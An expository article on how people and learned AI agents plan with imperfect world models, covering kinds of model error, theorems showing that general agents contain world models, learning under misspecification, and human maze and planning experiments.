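# Planning with imperfect world models in people and learned AI agents

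## What is a world model, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A world model is what an agent uses internally to predict the results of its actions. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its model can be explicit, like a map or a set of equations, or implicit in the way the agent behaves. An agent plans by using its model to predict the outcome of each available action, then taking the action whose predicted outcome looks best. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the AI company World Labs, traces the modern phrase "world model" to that proposal.

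Small-scale models leave things out and contain some errors, but people get through most days with them. Engineers now build AI agents that learn their models from data, and some researchers worry that these agents will do harm because their models are wrong. Judging whether this worry is justified requires a clear account of what a planner computes and the separate ways that computation can go wrong.

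The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of the term in AI. Researchers apply it both to the planning modules of game-playing agents and to video generators that do not represent actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) broadly defines a world model as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. For planning, the model's predictions must also depend on the agent's actions. A network trained on video without action labels averages over whatever the people in the footage did, as Zhu points out, so an agent cannot use it directly to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

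### The parts of a planning problem

A courier must take a parcel across a river. The tunnel takes 15 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 30 if it is closed, since the courier then has to turn back and drive round. The bridge is not visible from the fork in the road.

The usual notation for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out at textbook length. A state $s$ is a complete description of the situation at one moment: where the courier is, whether the bridge is open. An action $a$ is something the agent can do there. The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and it is the core of a world model. The reward $R(s, a)$ is a number for how good the immediate result is (for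 the courier, minus the minutes spent). A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Researchers call this sum the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans for. A discount factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. With a discount factor of 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

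Planning means looking for the policy with the highest value. The best achievable value, $V^*$, obeys Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

In words, the value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The world model enters the equation through $P$, which an agent seldom knows and has to estimate. Agents commonly plan as if the estimate were true, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. An agent that does this can solve the equation correctly and still act badly if its estimate of $P$ is wrong.

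The courier's model has this problem. In it, the bridge is open with probability 0.95, so the expected time by bridge is $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 30 = 11$ minutes, and the courier takes the bridge. The true probability is 0.5, so the expected time is actually 20 minutes, five more than by the tunnel.

If the true probability is $p$, the bridge takes $30 - 20p$ minutes on average, so it is faster than the 15-minute tunnel when $p$ is above 0.75. In the table, the courier's belief stays at 0.95 while the true probability varies.

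| True probability that the bridge is open | Real expected time by bridge (min) | Error in the predicted time (min) | Time lost by taking the bridge (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 5 |

As long as the true value stays above 0.75, the error does no harm, because the courier still takes the better road, even though they arrive later than predicted. The harm also doesn't depend simply on the size of the error. If the true value is 0.76, a belief of 0.95 does no harm, while a belief of 0.74, which is far closer, leads the courier to take the tunnel and waste 12 seconds. This is why there is interest in decision-relevant error, which is error about the features of the world that affect which action is best.

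### Habits, fixed plans and replanning

An agent can act sensibly without planning by storing how well its past actions turned out and repeating those that worked. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, place this habitual method and planning at opposite ends of a spectrum. A planner uses its internal model to build a tree of possible futures, with the present state at the root, and searches the tree for the best branch. The habitual method needs no transition model and little computation, because it only keeps a running value for each action and adjusts it slightly when the outcome differs from what was expected.

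Psychologists distinguish planning from habit by making a reward less desirable after training. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and then test the rat without giving it any food. A rat that plans presses less at once, because it can work out that the lever leads to food it no longer wants. A rat acting out of habit keeps pressing. People show the same pattern. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that Dolan and Dayan review, people with little training stopped working for a food they had lost interest in, while people with extensive training kept going.

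In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) had 70 people steer a character across a five-by-five grid, making four moves in six seconds to hit a points target that kept changing. The best account of their choices combined planning toward the target with a tendency to repeat earlier sequences of moves, regardless of what those had earned. This suggests that habit may involve more than repeating rewarded actions. A person who does something foolish may therefore have a good model and not be using it, so a mistake doesn't necessarily show that the person's model is wrong.

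A courier who has learned from years of quick crossings that the bridge is good will keep using it for a while after the closures begin. A courier who plans will switch roads on hearing about the closures, but would switch just as quickly if the report were false.

Planners with the same correct model can also differ in whether they see the result of one move before choosing the next. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each either up or down. Moving down first earns 20 for certain. Moving up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. An agent that must fix both moves in advance should start with down, because any fixed plan that starts with up averages 15. An agent that can see where it is before choosing its second move should start with up, because it can then earn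 30 every time.

Replanning means acting, observing the result and planning again from there. In many robots, the controller computes a whole sequence of actions, executes only the first, takes a new observation and recomputes. These observations correct some of the prediction errors before they grow. But in Murphy's example, an agent that replans at every step, while assuming each time that it must commit to a full sequence, still goes down at the start and collects 20. To get the 30, it has to foresee that it will be able to look.

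A sign at the fork showing whether the bridge is open would help the courier as much. If the bridge is open half the time, a courier who reads the sign averages 12.5 minutes and no longer needs to know the probability.

### Five kinds of model error

Model error is any difference between what the model predicts and what happens. Kinds of model error differ mainly in whether more experience corrects them.

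The mildest kind of error is random noise. Some of it comes from the environment rather than the model. If the bridge is open half the time, a courier who knows this will still be surprised on many mornings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such models fail, distinguishes this randomness from the model's own uncertainty. The model's part of the noise comes from learning from too few cases. A courier who estimates the probability from ten mornings will see the bridge open on eight or more of them about one time in eighteen, and will then wrongly prefer it. With a hundred mornings, this mistake almost never happens.

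Systematic bias does not average out as observations accumulate. Suppose the courier learns about the bridge from colleagues who mention it only when they got across. Every report is true, but the courier's estimate of the chance of getting across is far too high. A thousand more such reports would make the courier more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

A model can also omit causes. Suppose the bridge closes only when it lifts for ships at high tide, and the courier's model leaves out tides. The courier's figure of 0.5 can be exactly right as an average but wrong at every particular hour. This courier always takes the 15-minute tunnel, while one who checked the tide table would average 12.5 minutes.

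A model can also include the right factor but divide it into categories that are too coarse. Suppose the courier distinguishes only weekdays from weekends, and the bridge closes for repairs every Monday and Tuesday. The bridge is then open on weekdays with probability 0.6. That is below 0.75, so the courier uses the tunnel every weekday and loses five minutes on each of the three days when the bridge is open. Robots that rely on cameras have the same problem. An image of a door may match many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing. Formally, coarse categories and omitted causes are much the same error, since in both cases the agent groups together situations it should distinguish. However, splitting an existing category is usually easier than thinking of a cause one has never considered.

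An agent is worst off when its model has the wrong variables. For example, the courier might predict crossing times from distance and speed, when the delays actually come from a permit check whose length depends on the papers each traveler carries. Adjusting the distances would not fix the predictions. Learned models can develop this problem while their test scores look fine. Murphy describes networks of limited capacity that learn to predict camera images and spend that capacity on the background, because it fills most of the pixels, leaving less for the small moving objects that matter for control. Zhu describes the extreme case, in which a network compresses every observation into the same constant code. The network can then predict the next code perfectly, but the code is useless for making decisions.

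Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the hypotheses the agent can entertain is true. Omitted causes, coarse categories and wrong variables all cause misspecification. According to Murphy, learned agents nearly always have misspecified models, since they are small compared with the environments they model. More data can then, at best, lead the agent to the least bad of its false hypotheses.

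A model can fit everything an agent usually does and still be wrong about actions it hasn't tried. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of the environment, which must cover any action the agent might take, from a model of the agent and environment as they actually interact. In their example, a hidden switch is either on or off, and the agent can reset it at random or hold it in place, seeing only a noisy reading. A model that covers arbitrarily long runs of holding needs infinitely many states, but if the agent's fixed routine never holds more than twice in a row, a finite model predicts everything that happens. Similarly, if a courier has always used the tunnel, a model can fit every trip on record and contain nothing about the bridge. Its errors will show only when the courier considers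 doing something new, as planning requires.

### Errors in the goal and in the search

A planner with an accurate model can still get a bad result if its goal is wrong. Suppose the parcel is a wedding cake, the tunnel road is full of potholes, and the dispatcher has told the courier only to minimise travel time. Even with a perfect model of traffic, tides and potholes, the courier picks the fastest road and ruins the cake. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between model and goal for machines, and note that a well-calibrated predictor does not correct a badly specified objective.

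An observer can't tell from one bad trip whether the courier had a faulty estimate or the wrong goal, but can test this by supplying the missing facts. The courier with the faulty bridge estimate changes roads when told that the true figure is 0.5, while the courier with the wrong goal can learn every fact about potholes and still take the same road. The two problems are harder to separate in learned systems, because many of them predict the reward along with the next state, so the same network can be wrong about both what is good and what will happen.

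The search can fail too. A planner has time to examine only some of the possible plans, so it may miss one that its model would have correctly rated as the best. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) splits a system's failure rate into model error and search error. It defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model, planning cost and computing budget, and search error as the rest. Better search removes search error, but searching a faulty model more thoroughly can also lead to model exploitation, in which the planner chooses a plan because the model is wrong about it.

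The concern about AI agents is that an agent may cause harm while pursuing a goal that people endorse, because its world model is wrong about something that matters. This can happen even if the agent is good at finding plans that its model rates highly. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. When the obstacle comes into view, it is too late for the robot to stop, although nothing in its goal favoured a collision.

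## Does a capable agent need a world model, and can it ever have a complete one?

An agent that runs on habit needs no transition model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general might not need one either, since a machine can keep looking at the world instead of representing it. Engineers have since built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without explicit models. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, even these agents must have learned accurate transition probabilities if they are reliably good at many different long tasks. "Learned" here means that an observer could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices.

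### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state in full, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent gets a goal rather than rewards. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can be joined into sequences, and a goal can allow a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes many steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

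In the theorem, a general agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns a single action. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any policy could have, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

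### Reading the probabilities off the agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent a series of tasks and observing its choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know what a robot courier's policy implies about how often a bridge is open. The robot will try the bridge 20 times, returning to the fork after each attempt. Before the first attempt, it takes an action that commits it to one of two ways to succeed. Either the bridge must be open at most $k$ times, or it must be open more than $k$ times. The experimenter repeats the task for $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and notes the value of $k$ at which the robot's choice changes.

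If the bridge is open half the time, the chance of at most 9 open crossings is 0.41 and the chance of at most 10 is 0.59. The best policy therefore bets on "more than $k$" up to $k = 9$ and switches at $k = 10$. The experimenter subtracts a half from the switching point, divides by the number of attempts and gets 0.475, close to the true value of 0.5. More attempts would give a finer estimate.

A robot that acted as though the bridge were open 95% of the time would not switch until $k = 19$. At $k = 15$ it would bet on more than 15 open crossings, a bet that wins 0.6% of the time, when the other bet wins 99.4% of the time. That robot fails the competence condition badly, so an agent that is competent at these goals can't be far wrong about the bridge.

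An imperfect agent is allowed to pick the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, and this blurs the switching point. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could switch at 9, 10 or 11, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.425 to 0.525. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ always satisfies

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

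where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Each attempt uses up two subgoals, so 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41. For a transition with true probability 0.5, the formula gives these largest possible errors:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
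| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must have accurate probabilities if it achieves that rate on very deep goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the event's probability. A competent agent could therefore treat the event as impossible, which matters for safety because the worst accidents tend to be rare.

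Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals does not need a model. To get across the river on the next move, the courier has to know which road is more likely to work, but not how likely. If every action were equally likely to work, any choice would be optimal, whether the probability was 0.01 or 0.99. An observer therefore could not learn that probability from the agent's choices.

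They tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's competence condition. However, these agents planned with explicit learned models, so the experiment tests the questioning method but gives no direct evidence that agents built without models acquire them.

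### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns the information contained in a policy. As Richens and colleagues say, it does not show that the agent consults a model when it plans. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions, even though nothing in it would look like a prediction.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original assumptions. The first was that the agent never randomises. The result still holds for agents that randomise, but only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best policy, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

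The second assumption was that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes proved the result without it, even for a world in which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. An agent that wanders at random will eventually try the bridge 20 times, whether or not it can tell that it has done so. It only needs to know at the start which count is more likely. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden probabilities. This makes the extension less useful for real agents than it sounds, because they mostly have to work from what they can see.

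Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of uniform competence. They proved that if an agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, and it is less than perfect, then some sufficiently deep goal will push it past any failure rate one cares to name. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. A web agent may complete an order with a hopelessly wrong model of pages it never visits, as long as it understands the login step and the checkout form. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose success depends on that transition. (The tester has to know the true probability already to issue the certificate.)

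The objection weakens the headline claim more than the proof. The proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, so an agent that is competent at just those goals still reveals that transition's probability. But the objection does mean that we can't infer from an agent being very capable that its model is accurate everywhere.

Richens and colleagues also infer from the theorem's contrapositive that no agent can be dependable at long tasks in an environment whose transition probabilities nobody can learn. An agent in such an environment will have to keep learning as it goes.

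### Why the model stays incomplete

The theorem's environment is finite and separate from the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, and his mind is big enough to hold the entire game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it and is smaller than it, so she can't store it in full detail. A complete model would also have to include Emmy and the model in her head.

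An agent that is part of the world can struggle to model it even when it has enough storage. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something different, so no map drawn in advance can be right. They also allow that a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions. Its model would be right in one sense, but it could work out only a few of the consequences.

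Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the point about size mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid where simple local rules can carry out any computation. The machine's internal state is finite, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce, and enlarging it never removes the limit. This doesn't show that the missing behaviour would be useful. Their stronger result, that an agent does worse if it ever stops learning, holds for agents whose objective is to keep their own behaviour complex yet predictable from experience, which is not a courier's objective.

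Decision theorists accepted incomplete models long before this. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage observed that a person who took "look before you leap" to its limit would have to plan for everything that could happen in their life before doing anything. People instead decide within a "small world", each state of which combines many states of the "grand world". The courier's two states, bridge open and bridge closed, each cover countless arrangements of traffic, weather and tide. Outcomes are simplified too. "Arrives in ten minutes" sounds final, but what happens afterward is still uncertain.

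Savage also proved that anyone whose preferences are consistent enough acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that those probabilities may be unrelated to the real environment, since one could fit them even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities by assuming that the agent succeeds, rather than that its preferences are consistent. Savage had no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought the choice depended on judgment and experience.

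### Learning when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that predict the data best. The usual guarantees require realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is in the set. An agent with a small world will often not meet this condition.

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but assumes that the probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6. At first it considers the two equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, since $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by $8/7$, so the odds rise over a long run of fair tosses. After 50 heads and 50 tails, they are about 790 to 1. With enough tosses, the agent becomes practically certain that the probability is 0.6, although it is actually 0.5.

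The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis fits the truth. It is the average, over real outcomes, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis. For a fair coin and a hypothesis $q$,

$$D(q) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{q} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{1-q}$$

which comes to 0.020 for $q = 0.6$ and 0.087 for $q = 0.3$. The gap, 0.067, is the average rate at which the log odds grow with each toss. Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966: as data accumulate, belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses have the smallest divergence from the truth.

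Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian's total prediction loss never exceeds that of its best hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, which is $\ln 2$ for this agent, however long the run. But the best hypothesis may not be good enough. The agent would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents. If it only has to predict the next toss, it predicts heads every time and loses nothing by doing so.

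Belief may also never settle. This can happen if the hypotheses are instead 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head then multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, either heads or tails typically leads by about 20, which puts the odds for the favored hypothesis above 3,000 to 1. The lead will keep switching between heads and tails forever. Most of the time, the agent is nearly certain of one hypothesis, though both are false. Preparing for the worst case among its hypotheses wouldn't protect it either, because the truth is not among them.

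### Actions that shape the evidence

In most planning problems, unlike a coin toss, what the agent observes depends on its beliefs, because they determine its actions. A courier who thinks the bridge is nearly always closed takes the tunnel every day and never finds out if that belief is wrong.

This can happen even when the true hypothesis is available and the agent observes the result of everything it does. In an example from *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), the average outcome is a straight-line function of the action, and the best action equals the line's slope. The true intercept and slope are both 10. An agent that believes the intercept is 34 and the slope is 4 chooses action 4 and expects an average outcome of $34 + 4 \times 4 = 50$. The real average is also 50, since $10 + 10 \times 4 = 50$. Because its prediction matches the real average,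 the agent has no reason to try the better action, 10.

Trying other actions would expose that error, but it doesn't help when all the agent's hypotheses are wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) analyse this case in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. They define a steady state in which the agent's actions are the best ones given its belief, and its belief is the best available fit to the data that those actions produce. They prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into such a state.

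One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor overlooks regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. Instead, the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. At first the instructor praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below. Criticism then seems to work, because the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, while the praised students get worse by the same amount.

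So the instructor starts criticising decent performances too, limited only by a dislike of saying false things. If the instructor loses two points of utility for every point by which the feedback misrepresents the performance, Esponda and Pouzo's equations give a steady state in which about 81% of students are criticised. The few who still get praise performed exceptionally well, and their next performances are now worse by 1.4 standard deviations on average. The instructor's harshness therefore makes the evidence for harshness look stronger. The instructor uses both praise and criticism all the time, so a lack of experimentation doesn't explain the error. A model that let the weight on the first performance vary would correct it, because the instructor could then learn from the data that both this weight and the effects of feedback are zero.

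Some false beliefs instead lead to actions whose results contradict them. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Demand is 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller considers only demand lines that are too flat to fit both points. The line that fits sales at the low price predicts demand of 10 at the high price, and so revenue of 100. The seller therefore tries the high price, but the sales there fit lines that make the low price look better. The seller can't settle on either price, and in the only steady state charges 10 one time in 36, earning 48 less each time than the low price would.

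A false model can also be harmless. Suppose a person earns 50,000 and pays no tax on the first 20,000 and 40% on the rest. The tax is 12,000, or 24% of the total. If they think tax is a flat share of income, they learn a rate of 24%, expect to keep 76 of the next 100 they earn, and work too much, because they will keep only 60. Suppose they instead think that the tax on each extra unit is the same at every income. This is also false, but they learn the 40% rate that applies near their own income and choose exactly the right amount of work.

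## How do people simplify the world in order to plan?

People often plan using only part of what they know and can see. Someone crossing a living room thinks about the coffee table in the way and ignores the bookshelf by the wall. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mathematical account of which details people keep and tests it on people solving mazes. The paper calls the simplified version of a task a construal.

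### Leaving out what is in plain view

Their account, value-guided construal, treats a task as a collection of cause-effect relations, such as "walking into the couch stops you" and "pulling the coffee table moves it". A construal $c$ is a subset of these relations. Multiplying the chosen relations together gives a simplified transition model:

$$P_c(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{Z(s,a)} \prod_{i \in c} w_i(s' \mid s,a)$$

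where $w_i$ is the weight that relation $i$ gives to each next state, and dividing by $Z(s,a)$, the sum of these products over all next states, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The person works out the best plan under this simplified model, $\pi_c$, but has to carry it out in the real room, where every relation applies. Someone who leaves out the couch may plan to drag the table backwards and then trip. So the value of a construal is the real-world utility of its plan, minus a cost of one for each relation included:

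$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

In the mazes, each relation is an obstacle that blocks movement, and the person loses one point for every move until they reach the goal. Suppose one of seven obstacles lies across the only shortest route, and the best way around it takes 14 moves. The other six obstacles touch neither route. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used, the person loses about 13 points by going around.

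| Obstacles in the construal | Cost of moving | Cost of thinking | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Only the one in the way | 13 | 1 | −14 |
| All seven | 13 | 7 | −20 |

A planner that leaves out the crucial obstacle walks into it and, in this model, keeps pushing forever, losing $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. The best construal contains only that obstacle.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, with a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles. The whole maze stayed on the screen while they moved, so they didn't have to search for or remember anything. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers divided the 84 obstacles by whether the model gave them more than an even chance of being in the construal, and again by whether their average awareness rating was above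 the middle of the scale. The two divisions agreed well but far from perfectly, with an association of 0.52 (1 would be complete agreement). People were generally less aware of obstacles they didn't need to consider, even though they could see them.

People may be poor judges of their own awareness, and they might just notice whatever they pass. A later experiment therefore used four mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still determined which route was best. The obstacles vanished once the person began to move. Afterward, the 78 participants were shown two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

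Two control groups saw the same layouts without planning. One watched for a red dot on patterns identical to the mazes, for as long as the original participants had spent looking. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along routes that the original participants had taken. After Ho and colleagues adjusted for the controls' answers, the model's coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.58 for recall accuracy, but proportionally more for confidence (0.10 to 0.04) and rated awareness (0.18 to 0.05). Looking and moving therefore account for much of people's reported awareness but little of their recall.

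The researchers also compared value-guided construal with ten rival predictors. Two came from search algorithms that examine promising routes without simplifying the maze, two from theories about long-run predictions and bottlenecks, and six from simple facts such as an obstacle's distance from the start. In a statistical model containing all eleven predictors, removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit on all nine measures.

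Some of what people notice seems to depend on where things are rather than how useful they are. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, by Castanheira and colleagues, analysed three maze experiments, one of them new, and found that people's awareness of an obstacle also depends on what surrounds it. Attention to one object spills over to its neighbours, much more in some people than in others.

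### Finding a good simplification

Value-guided construal takes far more work than planning once with every obstacle included. One has to test each construal's plan in the full maze to find its value, and with seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues say that their procedure gives the ideal answer but does not describe how people reach it.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that needs less computation. At first, the planner has only the start, the goal and the central cross in mind, and imagines walking the most obvious route. Before each imagined step, it checks the real maze. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to the construal and finds a new route from there. It gradually forgets obstacles it hasn't needed for a while.

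The two models fit the recall data from the original mazes about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. They differ more on a version in which people had to uncover each obstacle with the mouse. On two sets of mazes, the just-in-time model's correlations with what people uncovered were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

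A further experiment compared value-guided construal with the just-in-time model. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would land in, and then took a memory test on the obstacles. Some obstacles would certainly deflect the ball but not change its bucket. Others could change the bucket, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first group better, whereas value-guided construal predicts better memory for the second. Its predictions correlated with people's memory at −0.65, compared with 0.84 for the just-in-time model.

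This was a prediction task, so it doesn't refute value-guided construal for mazes. But it suggests that people keep the details they encounter while mentally simulating, which are often but not always the ones that matter. If so, what a person leaves out depends partly on which route they imagine first.

### Treating chance as certainty

Unlike the mazes, the game in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) involved randomness. Players chose left or right down a branching arrangement of treasure chests, each labelled with a number from 1 to 9. There were three experiments with 100 people each. In one, some "mystery" chests gave a random amount regardless of their labels. In another, the chests further down could change value after every move. In the third, the game sometimes reversed the player's choice. The players always knew the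 odds.

In all three experiments, people spent less time thinking before their first move as the randomness increased. The models that best fit their choices searched only a limited number of rows ahead and determinized the game, meaning they treated it as if nothing in it were random. As randomness increased, the fitted models became less sensitive to differences in value, which made their choices less consistent, but they did not search fewer rows ahead.

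In the mystery-chest game, a player who determinizes, ignoring the randomness, picks the same path as one who calculates expected values, as long as some labels are genuine. If a fraction $q$ of the chests are mysteries, a chest labelled $\ell$ is worth $(1-q)\ell + 5q$ on average. With $q = 0.5$, a 9 is worth 7 and a 1 is worth 3, so the differences shrink but the order stays the same. The two kinds of player are therefore hard to tell apart. The clearest evidence for determinizing comes from the fully random conditions, where someone calculating expected values should be indifferent. People still preferred the larger numbers, although this didn't lower their expected reward.

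Determinizing can be a mistake when the game can reverse a player's choice. If it reverses a quarter of choices, aiming for a 9 next to a 1 is worth 7 on average, while aiming for a 9 next to an 8 is worth 8.75. A player who determinizes ignores the possible reversal and values both options at 9.

Lei and colleagues note that their game suited this shortcut, and they don't claim that people ignore chance everywhere. They also point to FF-Replan, a computer program that won an international competition for planning under uncertainty. It assumes that each action will have its most likely result, and makes a new plan when the result is different.

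People also put off detailed planning when the goal is distant. Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, gave 89 people a game of 15 turns in which random offers let them build up two point totals. They earned 5 cents if one total reached ten and 10 cents if both did. Early in the game, 42% of choices differed from those of an optimal planner, but by the end people played almost optimally. Their early choices fitted a general preference either for pursuing both goals at once or for securing one first. Early departures from the optimum may do little harm because later random offers can still change the outcome.

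### Collapsing many steps into one prediction

A person can also plan by remembering where they usually end up after setting out in a given direction, without imagining each stage of the journey. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this memory a successor representation. It differs from habit because it stores places rather than rewards, so news about a place changes the person's choice at once. But it can mislead them if they behave differently along the way than they have before.

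*Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (Kahn and Daw, 2025) tested this with 100 people who sailed to one of two islands and then chose one of two boats there, each with its own chance of giving treasure. Between voyages, a random boat visited the player's home island and showed whether it had treasure. The player hadn't chosen an island on those turns, so what they saw could affect their next choice of island only through some model of which boat was where.

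The chances changed every 16 to 24 turns. The table shows what each method recommends to a player who knows the new chances and has always chosen the second boat on each island.

| Situation | Island A: chances for boats 1 and 2 | Island B: chances for boats 1 and 2 | Choice from long-run prediction | Choice from step-by-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15%, 85% | 32.5%, 67.5% | A | A |
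| Better island changes, better boats don't | 32.5%, 67.5% | 15%, 85% | B | B |
| Better boats change too | 67.5%, 32.5% | 85%, 15% | A (wrong) | B |

In the last row, the long-run prediction is still based on the player taking the second boat, so the comparison is between 32.5% and 15% and leaves out the 85% boat on island B.

People combined long-run prediction with step-by-step planning. The long-run prediction had 60% of the weight after changes that kept the same boats better, and 34% after changes that reversed which boats were better. Its estimated weight was lower after reversals for 93 of the 100 people. People seem to have relied less on this shortcut when it had just become misleading. The task can't show how much effort the shortcut saves, because step-by-step planning here only means picking the larger of two numbers for each island.

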